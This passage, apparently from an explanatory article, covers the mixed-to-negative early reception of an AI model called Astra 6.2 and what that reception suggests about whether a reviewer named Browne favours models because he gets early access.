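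This time most users leaned the same way. Ten days later, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that feedback on Astra had been mostly negative. He found that it could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what the user wanted. Altman called the new models' intelligence extraordinary but conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making them "nice to work with". Astra was also the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can learn unfamiliar games by playing them. Calling Astra the "worst ever" on release day was therefore another very confident early verdict of the kind Birchtree had warned against, even if more people agreed with this one.

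The Astra review weakens the claim that Browne praises models simply because he gets early access. It is weaker evidence about August 2025, because a reviewer who has been called a shill has a reason to be harsher next time. OpenAI had let him test another model after he publicly complained about GPT-5, so the complaint did not end his early access.
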